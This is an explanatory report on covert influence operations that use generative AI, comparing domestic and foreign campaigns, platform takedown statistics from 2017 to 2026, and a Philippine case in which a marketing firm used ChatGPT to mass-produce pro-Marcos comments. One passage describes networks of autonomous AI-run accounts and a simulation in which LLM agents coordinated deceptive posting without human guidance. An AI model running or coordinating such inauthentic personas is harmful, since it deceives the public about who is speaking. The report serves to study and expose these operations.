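# AI-enabled influence operations by domestic actors, and defenses built against foreign ones

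## What influence operations are and who defends against them

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public opinion by people who hide who they are. They typically work through fake social media accounts, invented journalists or experts, and websites that pose as independent institutions. Governments, political parties, activists and marketing firms working for paying clients (influence-for-hire) all run such operations. Many operators target people in their own country. But the laws, agencies and public reports that deal with influence operations took much of their present shape after Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election, and their designers had mostly foreign states in mind. This mismatch matters more now that generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, can do much of the work.

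Published definitions of influence operations vary slightly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes them as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) defines them more broadly as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal", without mentioning concealment. A good deal of ordinary politics might fit Facebook's definition, so a definition should include concealment.

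Influence operations deceive readers about who is speaking, and often about how many people agree, but what they post doesn't have to be false. Nathaniel Gleicher wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, a 2019 statement of Facebook's policy, that most of what these campaigns post isn't provably false and would count as acceptable political speech if real supporters had posted it.

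### Domestic operations, foreign operations and coordinated inauthentic behavior

A domestic operation is an influence operation whose operators and audience are in the same country. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes a clear example. Users linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, asked ChatGPT to analyze posts about Philippine politics and then write short comments in bulk, in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Dozens of TikTok accounts, as well as accounts on Facebook, posted the comments, which looked to readers like the opinions of fellow Filipinos. They typically praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticized Vice President Sara Duterte.

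A foreign operation targets people outside the operators' own country. The campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 very likely came from Russia. Its operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian, but they wrote their prompts in Russian and needed software to disguise their location, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages.

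Clues like these are much rarer in domestic operations. Domestic operators write idiomatically, log on from the same places as real citizens, and know the local jokes. For example, some of the Philippine comments called Duterte "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in the *Shrek* films.

Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is a narrower term specific to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The current rules in Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* define it as a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods "to evade detection or appear authentic". In an early example, Facebook announced in September 2017 that about 470 fake accounts and pages, probably operated from Russia, had bought roughly 3,000 ads for about $100,000 (Abramson, 2017). An influence operation can also work without CIB, for instance by planting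 articles in newspapers. CIB can be domestic or foreign, and Meta has a separate category, "Foreign Interference", for CIB whose operators are outside the audience's country. Earlier versions of the rules also had a category for operations attributable to a government, but the current text does not.

### Open campaigning, with and without AI

Open campaigning is persuasion by a named sponsor, and it can be unfair or false. In the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas, a conservative nonprofit called Citizens for Sanity published an AI-made video in which the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children, as Tuquero reported in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (2026). The Senate campaign arm of the Republican Party made its own deepfake of Talarico, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*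 (2026). Talarico never did or filmed any of this. But both publishers were known, so voters, reporters and the candidate could answer them by name.

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, according to a count cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). No federal rule requires such ads to disclose the use of AI (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70 percent of them without a disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). However misleading these ads may be, omitting the disclosure doesn't hide their sponsors, so they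 are not influence operations in the sense that matters for the rest of the subject.

The border is sometimes unclear. Viewers may not be able to tell from a group's name who funds it, and a campaign may pay people to post as though the idea were their own. In such cases, the useful test is whether an ordinary reader could find out who is really speaking.

### Two senses of "domestic"

An operation can be domestic in two senses. The sense defined above compares the operators' country with the audience's, so the Comm&Sense campaign was domestic because Filipinos were addressing Filipinos. The second sense compares the operators' country with the defender's. To OpenAI, which banned the accounts, the firm was a foreign customer meddling in a foreign country's politics.

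An operation aimed at the operators' own country is often foreign to the company that catches it, because a handful of American companies police speech for much of the world. A list of domestic operations that these companies have caught may therefore include few or no American operators. Such a list is good evidence that the companies will act against people who deceive their fellow citizens, but much weaker evidence of what they do when those people are the companies' own neighbors, customers and future regulators.

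Operators in a defender's own country are the hardest to act against, for reasons partly legal and partly political. A US company is unlikely to face hearings in Washington for banning a Philippine marketing firm such as Comm&Sense, but if it bans an American consultancy in an election year, one of the two parties will probably accuse it of taking sides. The US government is more constrained, because the Constitution gives domestic political speech, including anonymous speech, some of its strongest protection. Other governments can face a similar problem, as the authorities in Manila would with Comm&Sense, a local firm whose comments favored the sitting president.

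Some operations are hard to classify as foreign or domestic. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned well before the current generation of chatbots that the line between the two was blurring and that private companies were selling influence as a service. A foreign government can hire a local firm, or a local party can hire a foreign one. In the Russian campaign of 2026, for example, OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

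### What generative AI adds

People used to write the posts for fake accounts, and they repeated themselves when they got tired. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, published by The Regulatory Review, explains that this repetition helped platforms and researchers spot older networks. A language model can write thousands of differently worded comments, give each account a biography and a voice, and let an operator write in a language they barely speak. Image and video tools can generate faces, logos and scenes of events that never happened.

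Influence operations have recently begun to automate the conversation itself. In September 2026 a New York Times investigation described groups in China, Iran and Israel that had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*. Anyone can download and run such models, and their makers can't see how they are used. In a simulation reported in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents with a shared goal and no human guidance reproduced coordination strategies typical of real operations. The more structure the researchers gave the agents, the more tightly they synchronized. The network and its bystanders were simulated, however, so the results may not hold on real platforms.

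A campaign can produce a lot of content without influencing many people. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta accepted that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but left open whether they change public opinion. The Philippine campaign is a reason for less alarm, since none of the comments that OpenAI located drew more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most drew none.

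### The four defenders

AI companies are the newest defenders. They can read an operator's requests, which sometimes include sales pitches to clients or reports to a boss, and they can close the account. OpenAI has published findings on such campaigns since at least 2024, when it released *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*. But AI companies see only part of a campaign. Most of the Russian institute's website, for example, was made without ChatGPT. The companies also differ in what they forbid and whom they name.

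Platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and X see the accounts themselves and signs that one person controls many of them. They can remove a whole network at once, which is called a takedown. Good Morning America reported that Meta had announced more than 200 takedowns by the end of 2022, about two-thirds of them against networks that targeted audiences in their own countries.

Outside researchers at universities, newsrooms and specialist firms compare activity across platforms, which no single company can easily do. They cannot remove content, and they depend on data that companies choose or are required to share. They are also vulnerable to political attack. DiResta helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, a project the Stanford Internet Observatory started to study the 2020 US election. In 2026 a senior State Department official called this kind of work "censorship-by-proxy", an accusation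 DiResta (2026) rejects in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*.

Only governments can compel, seize and prosecute. In July 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 social media accounts that Russian actors had used for a bot farm with AI-made personas. The department could tie that operation to a foreign government, and it is much less clear what it could have done about an identical network run by Americans.

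### How 2016 set the pattern

Russia's 2016 campaign shaped how platforms, researchers and the US government work against influence operations, and AI companies later joined a field with established practices. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan Report on Russia’s Use of Social Media* (2019) describes how staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-backed organization, posed as American activists, targeted African-Americans more than any other group, and persuaded unwitting Americans to sign petitions and help with rallies. The agency's Instagram activity rose by 238 percent after election day. Two outside teams, one from the firm New Knowledge and the other from the University of Oxford and the firm Graphika, had analyzed the agency's activity for the committee.

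The US government responded by creating bodies that, as their names indicate, focus on foreign influence. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) created its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017 as a direct result of the Russian campaign. After the 2018 midterms, the FBI expanded the task force's scope to include China, Iran and other adversaries. The Department of Homeland Security set up a second task force in May 2018, according to *Countering Foreign Influence Task Force*, a web page from CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Congress added a Foreign Malign Influence Center in 2019.

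The FBI's method also left out purely American operations, because it began with intelligence about a particular foreign actor. FBI officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that their approach was "actor-driven versus content-driven", and they did not watch social media for suspicious narratives. They passed their intelligence to the platforms, which decided what to do. Activity counted as foreign malign influence only if it had a link to a foreign actor or a proxy.

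The focus on foreign operations was partly deliberate, and there is a good case for it. The Justice Department's inspector general warned that contacts between the FBI and social media platforms could raise First Amendment concerns if they looked like pressure to remove speech. To search for covert domestic campaigns, a government would first have to monitor its own citizens' political speech.

Companies distinguished less sharply between foreign and domestic operations. Gleicher noted in 2019 that Facebook was also finding operations run by domestic groups and commercial firms, and the policy banned their networks too. For operations by foreign actors or by any government, including a government that targets its own citizens, Facebook promised its broadest penalties and an immediate announcement. It would normally disclose domestic networks without government backing in a periodic report,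 with exceptions for cases such as those directly linked to a civic event. News readers would therefore have heard more about foreign operators.

The U.S. government has since dismantled some of its defenses against foreign influence operations. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force in February 2025, as one of her first acts in office, CyberScoop (2025) reported. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, has also closed. As of 2026, the remaining defenses don't cover domestic operations and are weaker against the foreign ones they were built to counter.

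### Four questions for every case

A domestic operation can slip past its defenders at several points, and the remedy depends on which one it was. Four questions separate them.

The first is whether any rule forbade the conduct. The rule may be a statute, a platform's policy or an AI company's terms of use, and these often differ. A paid network of fake commenters can break Meta's rules without breaking any law.

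The next question is whether anyone detected the operation and, if so, who. AI companies and platforms may each notice campaigns that the other missed, and a journalist with a leaked document may find one before either does.

The third question is whether anyone reported the operation publicly. Companies remove far more than they describe. Meta says its threat reports, which describe misuse it has found and stopped, "are not meant to cover the entire universe of enforcements". If a country doesn't appear in them, there may have been no operation, or nobody found it, or the company dealt with it without reporting it.

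The last question is whether a government could lawfully act, and under what power. The answer may be no because lawmakers didn't foresee the case, or because the law deliberately protects the speaker and closing that gap would do more harm than leaving it open.

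## Platform takedown records, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, Meta has published descriptions of the networks it removes, so its record is the best place to look for a trend. Domestic operations grew to a clear majority of Meta's cases by 2021 but are almost absent from its 2026 reports, while Google still lists dozens of them. A takedown record covers only operations that a company looked for, found and decided to describe, so a change in any of those steps can look like a change in the operations.

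### Meta's cases up to 2022

In 2017 Facebook removed only one network for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), and it was Russian. Domestic networks made up 37 percent of takedowns in 2019 and a little over half in 2020 (Looft, 2022, *Online deception campaigns on the rise, new Meta report shows*). Of the 52 networks Meta removed in 2021, about 33 (64 percent) targeted their own country, 11 (21 percent) targeted people abroad and 8 (15 percent) did both.

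The two-thirds share for the 200-odd networks removed by the end of 2022 uses a broader definition than the 64 percent for 2021. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) counted every network that focused "wholly or partially" on domestic audiences, including those that also targeted foreign audiences. By that definition, the share for 2021 alone is 79 percent.

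The balance between domestic and foreign targeting varied widely by region. Around 90 percent of the networks from Asia-Pacific, sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America were wholly or partly domestic. Over two-thirds of those from Europe, the Middle East and North Africa were wholly or partly aimed abroad. A platform that spends more time on Russia and Iran will therefore report a lower domestic share, even if nothing changes anywhere else.

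Some of the domestic operators were governments. Nimmo and Agranovich mention agencies in Malaysia, Nicaragua, Thailand and Uganda that had targeted their own populations. The Nicaraguan network, which several government agencies ran together, had 896 Facebook accounts and 362 Instagram accounts. It began by discrediting opposition protesters and later praised the government.

Other operators were small businesses. Meta found 11 networks in Mexico in 2021, more than in any other country, and several of them belonged to political consultants or marketing firms. Gleicher told reporters that Mexican networks often targeted a single state or even one town, according to The Record's *After more than 200 takedowns, Meta confirms covert online campaigns have gone* (2022). At least one network supported two rivals for the same office.

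The early takedowns also involved American operators. In October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, Facebook removed a network that it traced to Rally Forge, a US marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point Action, and banned the firm. The Washington Post had reported the month before that the campaign was paying teenagers in Arizona to post its messages. The case is easy to overlook in Meta's (2024) list of takedowns, because that month's announcements have generic titles that name neither the firm nor the country. It is still the best evidence that the company will act against an American political contractor even shortly before an election.

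David Agranovich, the Facebook security executive who briefed reporters on the 2021 figures, gave two reasons for the rising domestic share. Amateurs had picked up tactics once limited to elite groups, and Facebook's investigators had become better at finding them, so some of the rise came from better detection.

### Thirty-one networks in 2025 and 2026

Meta published five threat reports between February 2025 and August 2026, which together cover removals from October 2024 to about June 2026.

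Each network that Meta describes as newly removed is one case in the count below. A case is domestic if Meta places the operators in one country and that country is also the main audience. The count excludes updates on operations that Meta had already exposed, such as the original Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that imitated the websites of real newspapers, and a new attribution for an old Iranian campaign. It includes three newer campaigns by the organizations behind Doppelganger because Meta describes each as a separate network.

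| Report | Removals covered | Networks | Domestic | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Late 2024 | 3 | 1 (Ghana) | 0 |
| May 2025 | Early 2025 | 3 | 1 (Romania) | 0 |
| December 2025 | April to September 2025 | 7 | 3 (India, Moldova, Poland) | 2 |
| March 2026 | Late 2025 | 6 | 1 (Pakistan) | 0 |
| August 2026 | Mostly the first half of 2026 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 months | 31 | 6 | 4 |

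Six of the 31 cases, or 19 percent, were domestic, and four more were borderline. Two of the borderline cases were Russian campaigns that hired freelancers in African countries to address African audiences. The third was a network with operators in France and Spain that addressed France and seven African countries, and the fourth was a network with operators in Ukraine and Bulgaria that addressed ten countries, including Ukraine. Counting all four as domestic raises the share to 32 percent, which is still about half the share Meta reported for 2017 to 2022. In the two 2026 reports, the domestic share is 1 in 18, or 3 in 18 if borderline cases are included.

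The domestic operators were varied. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (February 2025) describes a fictitious youth movement called Empowering Ghana, whose fake accounts praised former Vice President Bawumia before the December 2024 election. OpenAI had noticed a small part of the activity and alerted Meta. According to Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (May 2025), the Romanian network spent about $177,000 on ads, the largest ad budget Meta reported for any of the 31.

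Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (December 2025) describes three more cases. In Poland, Meta traced a network of left-wing and right-wing personas to one individual, who used it to help the Law and Justice party and to promote the operators' real profiles. In Moldova, Meta traced a network to people associated with the executive committee of Gagauzia, an autonomous region, and suspected that they had used the region's resources. An Indian network used AI for its profile pictures, biographies, images, captions and comments, but Meta didn't say which side it supported. Pakistan's military ran the network in the remaining case, which is in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (March 2026).

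All twelve networks in Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) used generative AI in some form, from profile photos to automated production of text and video, and none was clearly domestic. Meta maintains that its methods, which rely on how accounts behave, still catch such networks.

### TikTok and Google

TikTok's figures show the opposite pattern, at least for 2024. It disrupted 15 influence operations and removed 3,001 accounts in the first four months of that year, according to its *Strengthening our approach to countering influence attempts* (2024). Most of those operations targeted people in their own country, according to The Boston Globe's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China*. Several of these domestic operations had more followers than the Chinese network in the headline, which targeted Americans and had 110,000. A pro-Ukraine network aimed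 at Ukrainians had more than 2 million, an Iraqi network had 448,000, and an Indonesian network promoting one presidential candidate had 148,000.

TikTok had a reason to publicize these removals, since Congress had just passed a law that would ban it unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok doesn't attribute operations to a particular government or company, so an outsider can't check whether a "domestic" network had a foreign client. In 2025, it took down three covert networks aimed at Filipino users around the midterm election, as South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down covert influence networks targeting Philippines midterm elections* reported. It also removed networks connected with Hungary's April 2026 election.

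Google publishes a quarterly bulletin with a short entry for each action it takes, mostly against YouTube channels. A typical entry gives the number of channels, their language, the position they took and sometimes a country that Google links them to. Google doesn't state the audience, so anyone counting domestic operations has to infer it. An entry counts as domestic here if Google links it to a country and the content concerns that country's politics.

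By that rule, about 25 of the 91 entries in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) are domestic, as are about 25 of the 158 in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). The apparent fall from 27 percent to 16 percent is due to an increase in entries that name no country, from 9 to 78. The number of entries that name a country barely changed, from 82 to 80.

About five in six of the unlabeled entries look domestic, such as Korean-language channels attacking the South Korean government or Indonesian-language channels praising the Indonesian government. If all of these are domestic, the domestic share of the second-quarter bulletin is more than half, and if none are, it is 16 percent. The bulletin can't narrow that range, because language is weak evidence of origin. In February 2026, for example, Google removed 148 channels that were promoting a politician from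 Benin in French, and it linked the channels to Bangladesh.

Google's entries are also not equivalent to Meta's networks, because several of them, such as the repeated actions against English, Hindi and Punjabi channels supporting "an Indian political party", may be rounds of removals against one campaign. Even so, Google listed 19 entries in six months that linked channels in India to content backing Indian parties, politicians or the government, while Meta described only one Indian network in 21 months.

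None of Meta's 31 networks came from the United States, but Google linked five sets of channels, 571 channels in all, to the country in the first half of 2026. One set supported the US government and another criticized it. A set of 157 channels backed one American party against another. In July 2024, Google had already blocked ten websites linked to "entities operating in the United States" that tried to persuade voters to run for office as independents, according to its *TAG Bulletin* (2024). So an American company does list American operators, although Google named neither the parties nor the people behind the channels.

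### Hired operators

Operations are harder to sort into foreign and domestic when contractors run them. In April 2026 Google removed 13 YouTube channels that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election, and linked them to Argentina. It also removed 110 channels that supported one Colombian candidate and criticized another, and linked those to Chile. Both networks count as foreign because their operators were outside Colombia.

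Google didn't say who, if anyone, was paying for the channels, which could look identical in three cases. If a Colombian campaign had hired a marketing firm in Santiago, Colombians would have been deceiving other Colombians through a foreign supplier, and the obvious remedy would be Colombian election law. If a third government had paid the same firm, it would be foreign interference, with the Chilean address hiding that government's role. If the channels belonged to Chileans with strong feelings about Colombia, there would be no client.

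In 2021 Meta removed a network that belonged to Wish Win, a firm in Mexico, which had spread a false story about former Honduran president Manuel Zelaya while his wife was running for president. Meta started its investigation after the news site Rest of World exposed the firm.

Meta sometimes classifies a network by where its operators are and sometimes by where it believes the clients are. It filed the Ghanaian network under Ghana, where most of the operators were, although the network led to DigitSol, a marketing firm from the United Arab Emirates with an office in Ghana. The African freelancers also lived in or near the countries they addressed, but Meta presented their work as Russian because it believed that the clients were in Russia. In August 2026, Meta headed a case "France & Spain" although it thought that the freelancers there were probably working for Russians too. Each choice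 is defensible, but together they mean that the same arrangement can count as domestic in one report and foreign in the next.

The freelancers' case also shows how a foreign sponsor can acquire nearly everything that makes a domestic operation hard to spot. People advertising as social media managers, some on the freelance marketplace Upwork, used their own established accounts to run Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets in countries including Mali, Nigeria and South Africa. The pages had about 621,400 followers, and the network spent about $107,300 on ads. Meta thought most of the freelancers did not know who was ultimately paying them. When Meta removed one, the sponsors quickly hired another.

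Meta assessed that a network in Israel worked for many clients at once. Its 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts included clusters of automated commenters, which used an AI company's model to write replies that fit each post. The operators called this method "Mother-Child" and used it against candidates in French municipal elections, in partisan campaigns in Togo and Gabon, and in a small effort around the New York mayoral race. Meta's label for the network, Israeli, correctly describes the operators, but some of the clients may have been local parties buying attacks on opponents in their own countries.

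A sensible record would list the operator, the client and the audience separately, and allow "unknown" as an entry. Meta's older reports sometimes come close to this. When Meta banned Digited Consulting, a firm in Benin that had posed as French and criticized President Macron, it wrote that the firm was "likely working on behalf of an unknown client".

### Why the domestic count fell

In 2021 Meta removed about 33 domestic networks and 11 foreign ones. From October 2024 to June 2026 it described 6 domestic networks and 21 clearly foreign ones, or between three and four domestic networks and 12 foreign ones a year. The domestic share fell because the domestic rate dropped by about 90 percent while the foreign rate hardly changed.

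The countries of origin show the same change. Russia and Iran accounted for 63 of the more than 200 networks that Meta had removed by the end of 2022, and for 17 of the latest 31. None of the 31 came from Latin America. Mexico ranked third at the end of 2022, with 13 networks. By August 2026 China was third with 14, so Mexico can have added at most one network after 2022, compared with 11 in 2021 alone.

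A drop in the number of domestic operations may be part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. Mexico held its largest-ever elections in June 2024, and some of the country's political consultants were still in business. Google's bulletins include plenty of domestic activity in India, Indonesia, Brazil and Hungary. The Comm&Sense campaign posted comments on Facebook as well as TikTok, yet no Philippine network is among the 31. It's more plausible that some operators have moved from Facebook to TikTok or YouTube. That would be a real decline on Meta's platforms, and the published figures can't rule it out.

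Less searching by Meta could also explain the drop in domestic cases. Agranovich credited better investigators for part of the earlier rise. A general cutback would have lowered the foreign count too, so if this explanation is right, the cut must have fallen mainly on domestic work or on the regions where domestic networks are most common. It may matter that two of the six domestic cases, in Ghana and Pakistan, began with a tip from another company. The explanation fits the numbers, but it remains a guess because Meta's threat reports don't break down its investigators' time by region.

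Automated removal could be a more innocent reason that some networks are missing from the takedown records. Meta removes hundreds of millions of fake accounts every quarter, usually before anyone reports them. Nimmo and Agranovich described the Mexican networks as less sophisticated than others, and automatic systems might delete a crude network's accounts one by one without an investigator noticing that they were connected. This would protect the public but leave no record of the network.

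Selective publication is harder to reconcile with Meta's own statements. In its March 2026 report, Meta exempted coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) from its usual caveat about incomplete reports and said that it aims to report comprehensively on the networks it disrupts. Meta said the report would summarize six further operations, but it contains only four summaries. The missing two wouldn't add to the domestic count, because Meta attributed all six operations to Russia, China and Iran. Even if it reports comprehensively, Meta must still judge which networks qualify as CIB.

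The timing of Meta's changes in report format means they explain little of the decline in domestic networks. Meta reported monthly for most of 2020 and 2021, quarterly from 2022, and twice a year from December 2025, when it also began to give more space to scams. But the two quarterly reports of early 2025, which were still devoted almost entirely to influence operations, already had only one domestic network each. A change of rules in December 2025 may better explain the most recent drop. Meta said then that it was simplifying its policies on inauthentic behavior, and the current text requires a sophisticated form of deception. If investigators now treat crude local networks as ordinary fake accounts, those networks would no longer appear in the reports. This could help explain why the domestic share fell from 5 in 13 in the 2025 reports to 1 in 18 in 2026, but not why Mexico disappeared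 from the reports earlier.

Google's bulletins, by contrast, have come to cover more countries. The bulletin for the third quarter of 2025 covered nine, according to PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations*. The bulletin for the second quarter of 2026 named 23 countries and Hong Kong. The number of countries with covert political campaigns on YouTube probably didn't more than double in nine months, so much of the increase may reflect changes in what Google detects or reports.

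The domestic share of operations in a platform's reports can be far from the true share if the platform detects domestic and foreign operations at different rates. Suppose there are 100 domestic operations and 50 foreign ones, so 67 percent are domestic. If a platform detects 10 percent of the domestic operations and 40 percent of the foreign ones, its report will accurately describe 10 domestic operations and 20 foreign ones, but readers will wrongly conclude that only 33 percent are domestic.

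The reported ratio of domestic to foreign operations equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates. Here the true ratio is 2 to 1 and the detection ratio is 1 to 4, which gives 1 to 2. If the platform then learned to detect domestic operations as well as foreign ones, the reported domestic share would rise from 33 to 67 percent even if the number of operations stayed the same. A similar change in detection may explain part of the rise between 2019 and 2021.

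The formula also works in reverse. If there are still two domestic operations for every foreign one, as in Meta's figures for 2017 to 2022, then Meta's recent count of 6 domestic networks and 25 others implies that a domestic operation was about one-eighth as likely as a foreign one to appear in a report. If the four borderline cases count as domestic, it was about one-quarter as likely. These estimates are only illustrative, because the earlier figures had biases of their own.

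This calculation counts an operation as detected only if the platform also published it. A platform that finds 10 percent of domestic operations and describes them all therefore produces the same report as one that finds 40 percent and describes a quarter of them. The first needs more investigators, while the second only needs to publish what it already knows. Meta could show which case applies to it by adding a count of all the networks it removed in each country, including those it chose not to describe.

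## The Philippines: a marketing firm's comments and two rival networks

Meta described no Philippine network among its 31 recent cases, but other investigators found at least six covert campaigns aimed at Filipinos between early 2025 and mid-2026. OpenAI found one and TikTok found three. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found two more working on the same Facebook pages. Five of the six appear to have been domestic and one was Chinese.

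Philippine politics in this period revolved around a feud between the Marcos and Duterte families. Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos Jr. and Sara Duterte won the presidency and vice presidency together in 2022 and then fell out. In March 2025 the Marcos government arrested Duterte's father, former president Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to the International Criminal Court to face charges of crimes against humanity. According to the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*, each camp won five Senate seats in the May 12 midterms, and liberal critics of both families won the other two. Covert campaigning was already an established trade, which researchers estimated was worth 1.5 billion pesos by the 2022 election.

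### Operation High Five

Comm&Sense, the marketing firm behind the pro-Marcos comments, used ChatGPT at three stages of its campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). It first had the model suggest themes for replies to political posts, then had it write batches of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer. Finally, it used the model to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for a current client and any future ones.

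OpenAI's investigators found the five TikTok channels mentioned in the pitches, which the operation had created to promote Marcos's agenda. The channels seem to have started posting in mid-February 2025, just as the midterm campaign period opened. All five posted the same videos with different captions. The accounts that posted the ChatGPT comments under these videos had no videos of their own, followed nobody and typically had 0 to 10 followers, so they probably existed to make the channels look popular. OpenAI named the operation "High Five" for its five channels, many emojis and generally cheerful tone.

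On Facebook, the operators replied to stories from mainstream news outlets, which had no apparent connection to the campaign. The accounts typically had no friends, and their first profile pictures dated from mid-December 2024, two months before the TikTok channels began posting. The "Princess Fiona" joke about Sara Duterte had appeared in memes for years, as Beltran reported in *Pro-Marcos Jnr Philippines-originated ChatGPT accounts banned over AI misuse*, so comments that used it would not have stood out.

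The operators told ChatGPT that they wanted to flood Facebook's comment sections, but they mostly failed. They generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News post that received about 23,000, less than 5 percent of the total. The TikTok channels look more successful. Each had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers, and their videos drew from under 100 to over 1 million views each.

OpenAI placed the campaign in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 (lowest impact) to 6. Category 2 means that an operation was active on several platforms but there is little evidence that real people picked up its content. The video with a million views is hard to reconcile with that rating if the viewers were real. OpenAI warned that the figures were unreliable because so many of the comments were fake, and only TikTok could check who was watching.

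The attribution to Comm&Sense rests largely on OpenAI's word, since OpenAI didn't publish the account data behind it. The same users also made some requests for ordinary commercial marketing, which fits a PR firm with several clients. OpenAI presumed there was a paying client but didn't name one. Praise for a president doesn't prove that his office paid for the campaign, because a party, a donor or a business ally could have the same motive.

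Comm&Sense, based in Makati, Metro Manila, had not answered a request for comment when Cabalza (2025) wrote *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*. The Influence Industry Project found that the firm's website and social media pages later went offline. OpenAI believes the operators tried several times to get back into ChatGPT after the ban.

The government came closest to replying months later, when it answered a different accusation. At a budget hearing in September 2025, lawmaker Marcoleta alleged that the Presidential Communications Office was paying people 7,000 pesos a month, plus phone credit, to post friendly comments and reactions. DZRH's *PCO denies paying reactors, vloggers to defend Marcos on social media* also mentions an allegation about 76 vloggers. The office's head, Dave Gomez, replied that the commenters were "organic, real people" and that the office retained none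 of them, according to Malaya's *Malacañang doesn't pay trolls, vloggers* (2025).

### The three networks on TikTok

TikTok removed three covert networks in April 2025, a few weeks before the vote. One had 124 accounts and more than 10,000 followers, and posted repetitive content for some candidates and against others. Another had 36 accounts and nearly 19,000 followers, and used invented personas to criticize one politician. The third had 29 accounts and just over 3,000 followers, and its accounts had the Philippine flag in their profiles.

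All three operated locally, according to the South China Morning Post, so they count as domestic. TikTok didn't say who ran them or which politicians they favored, and it didn't mention them publicly until May 21, nine days after the election. In the same update, TikTok said it had removed 573,000 fake accounts since March 24 and blocked another 550,000 spam accounts (Mateo, 2025, *Over 1.1 M TikTok accounts blocked during polls*).

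High Five was probably not one of the three networks that TikTok removed. Its five channels had at least 30,000 followers in total, while the most followed of the three networks had fewer than 19,000. Unless the follower counts changed greatly between the two investigations, OpenAI and TikTok caught different operations in the same election. OpenAI didn't say whether TikTok had removed the five channels or the commenters.

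TikTok also declined to act against most of a group of accounts that journalists had flagged. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organization, identified 45 accounts that seemed to be coordinating flattering videos of Alice Guo, a former mayor under investigation over offshore gambling operations. Hanopol, Caling and Taruc reported in *'À la carte' influence operations* (2025) that TikTok found no "strong evidence of any coordinated inauthentic behaviors". It banned two of the accounts for impersonation. TikTok allows fan accounts if their names make clear what they are, and outsiders can't easily distinguish paid fans from sincere ones. Nobody can tell whether the journalists or the platform judged the group correctly without TikTok's data.

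### Two networks on the same Facebook pages

DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign*, published on June 30, 2026, describes two networks that commented on posts by left-wing activists. The domestic network accused the activists of working for the communist insurgency. Filipinos call this red-tagging, and it often precedes harassment or violence. The Chinese network instead used the activists' comment sections to attack Marcos and promote Sara Duterte. Under one post by the League of Filipino Students, a leftist student group, every comment visible in DFRLab's screenshot came from one of the two networks.

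The insurgency is real, though it has shrunk to fewer than 900 fighters. On April 19, 2026, the army killed two university students and others in a clash with the rebels. The army says all the dead were combatants, while student groups say the two students were civilians. The domestic network focused on activists' posts from the protests that followed.

DFRLab found 27 activist pages that the domestic network had targeted. Many of the commenters had locked profiles, but some had left their lists of liked pages public. The same six obscure pages, all created between February and April 2026, kept appearing on those lists. Several had names based on the groups they attacked, such as "UPLB Perspective Exposed", after a student publication. Largely the same profiles liked, shared and commented on all six, often with identical text.

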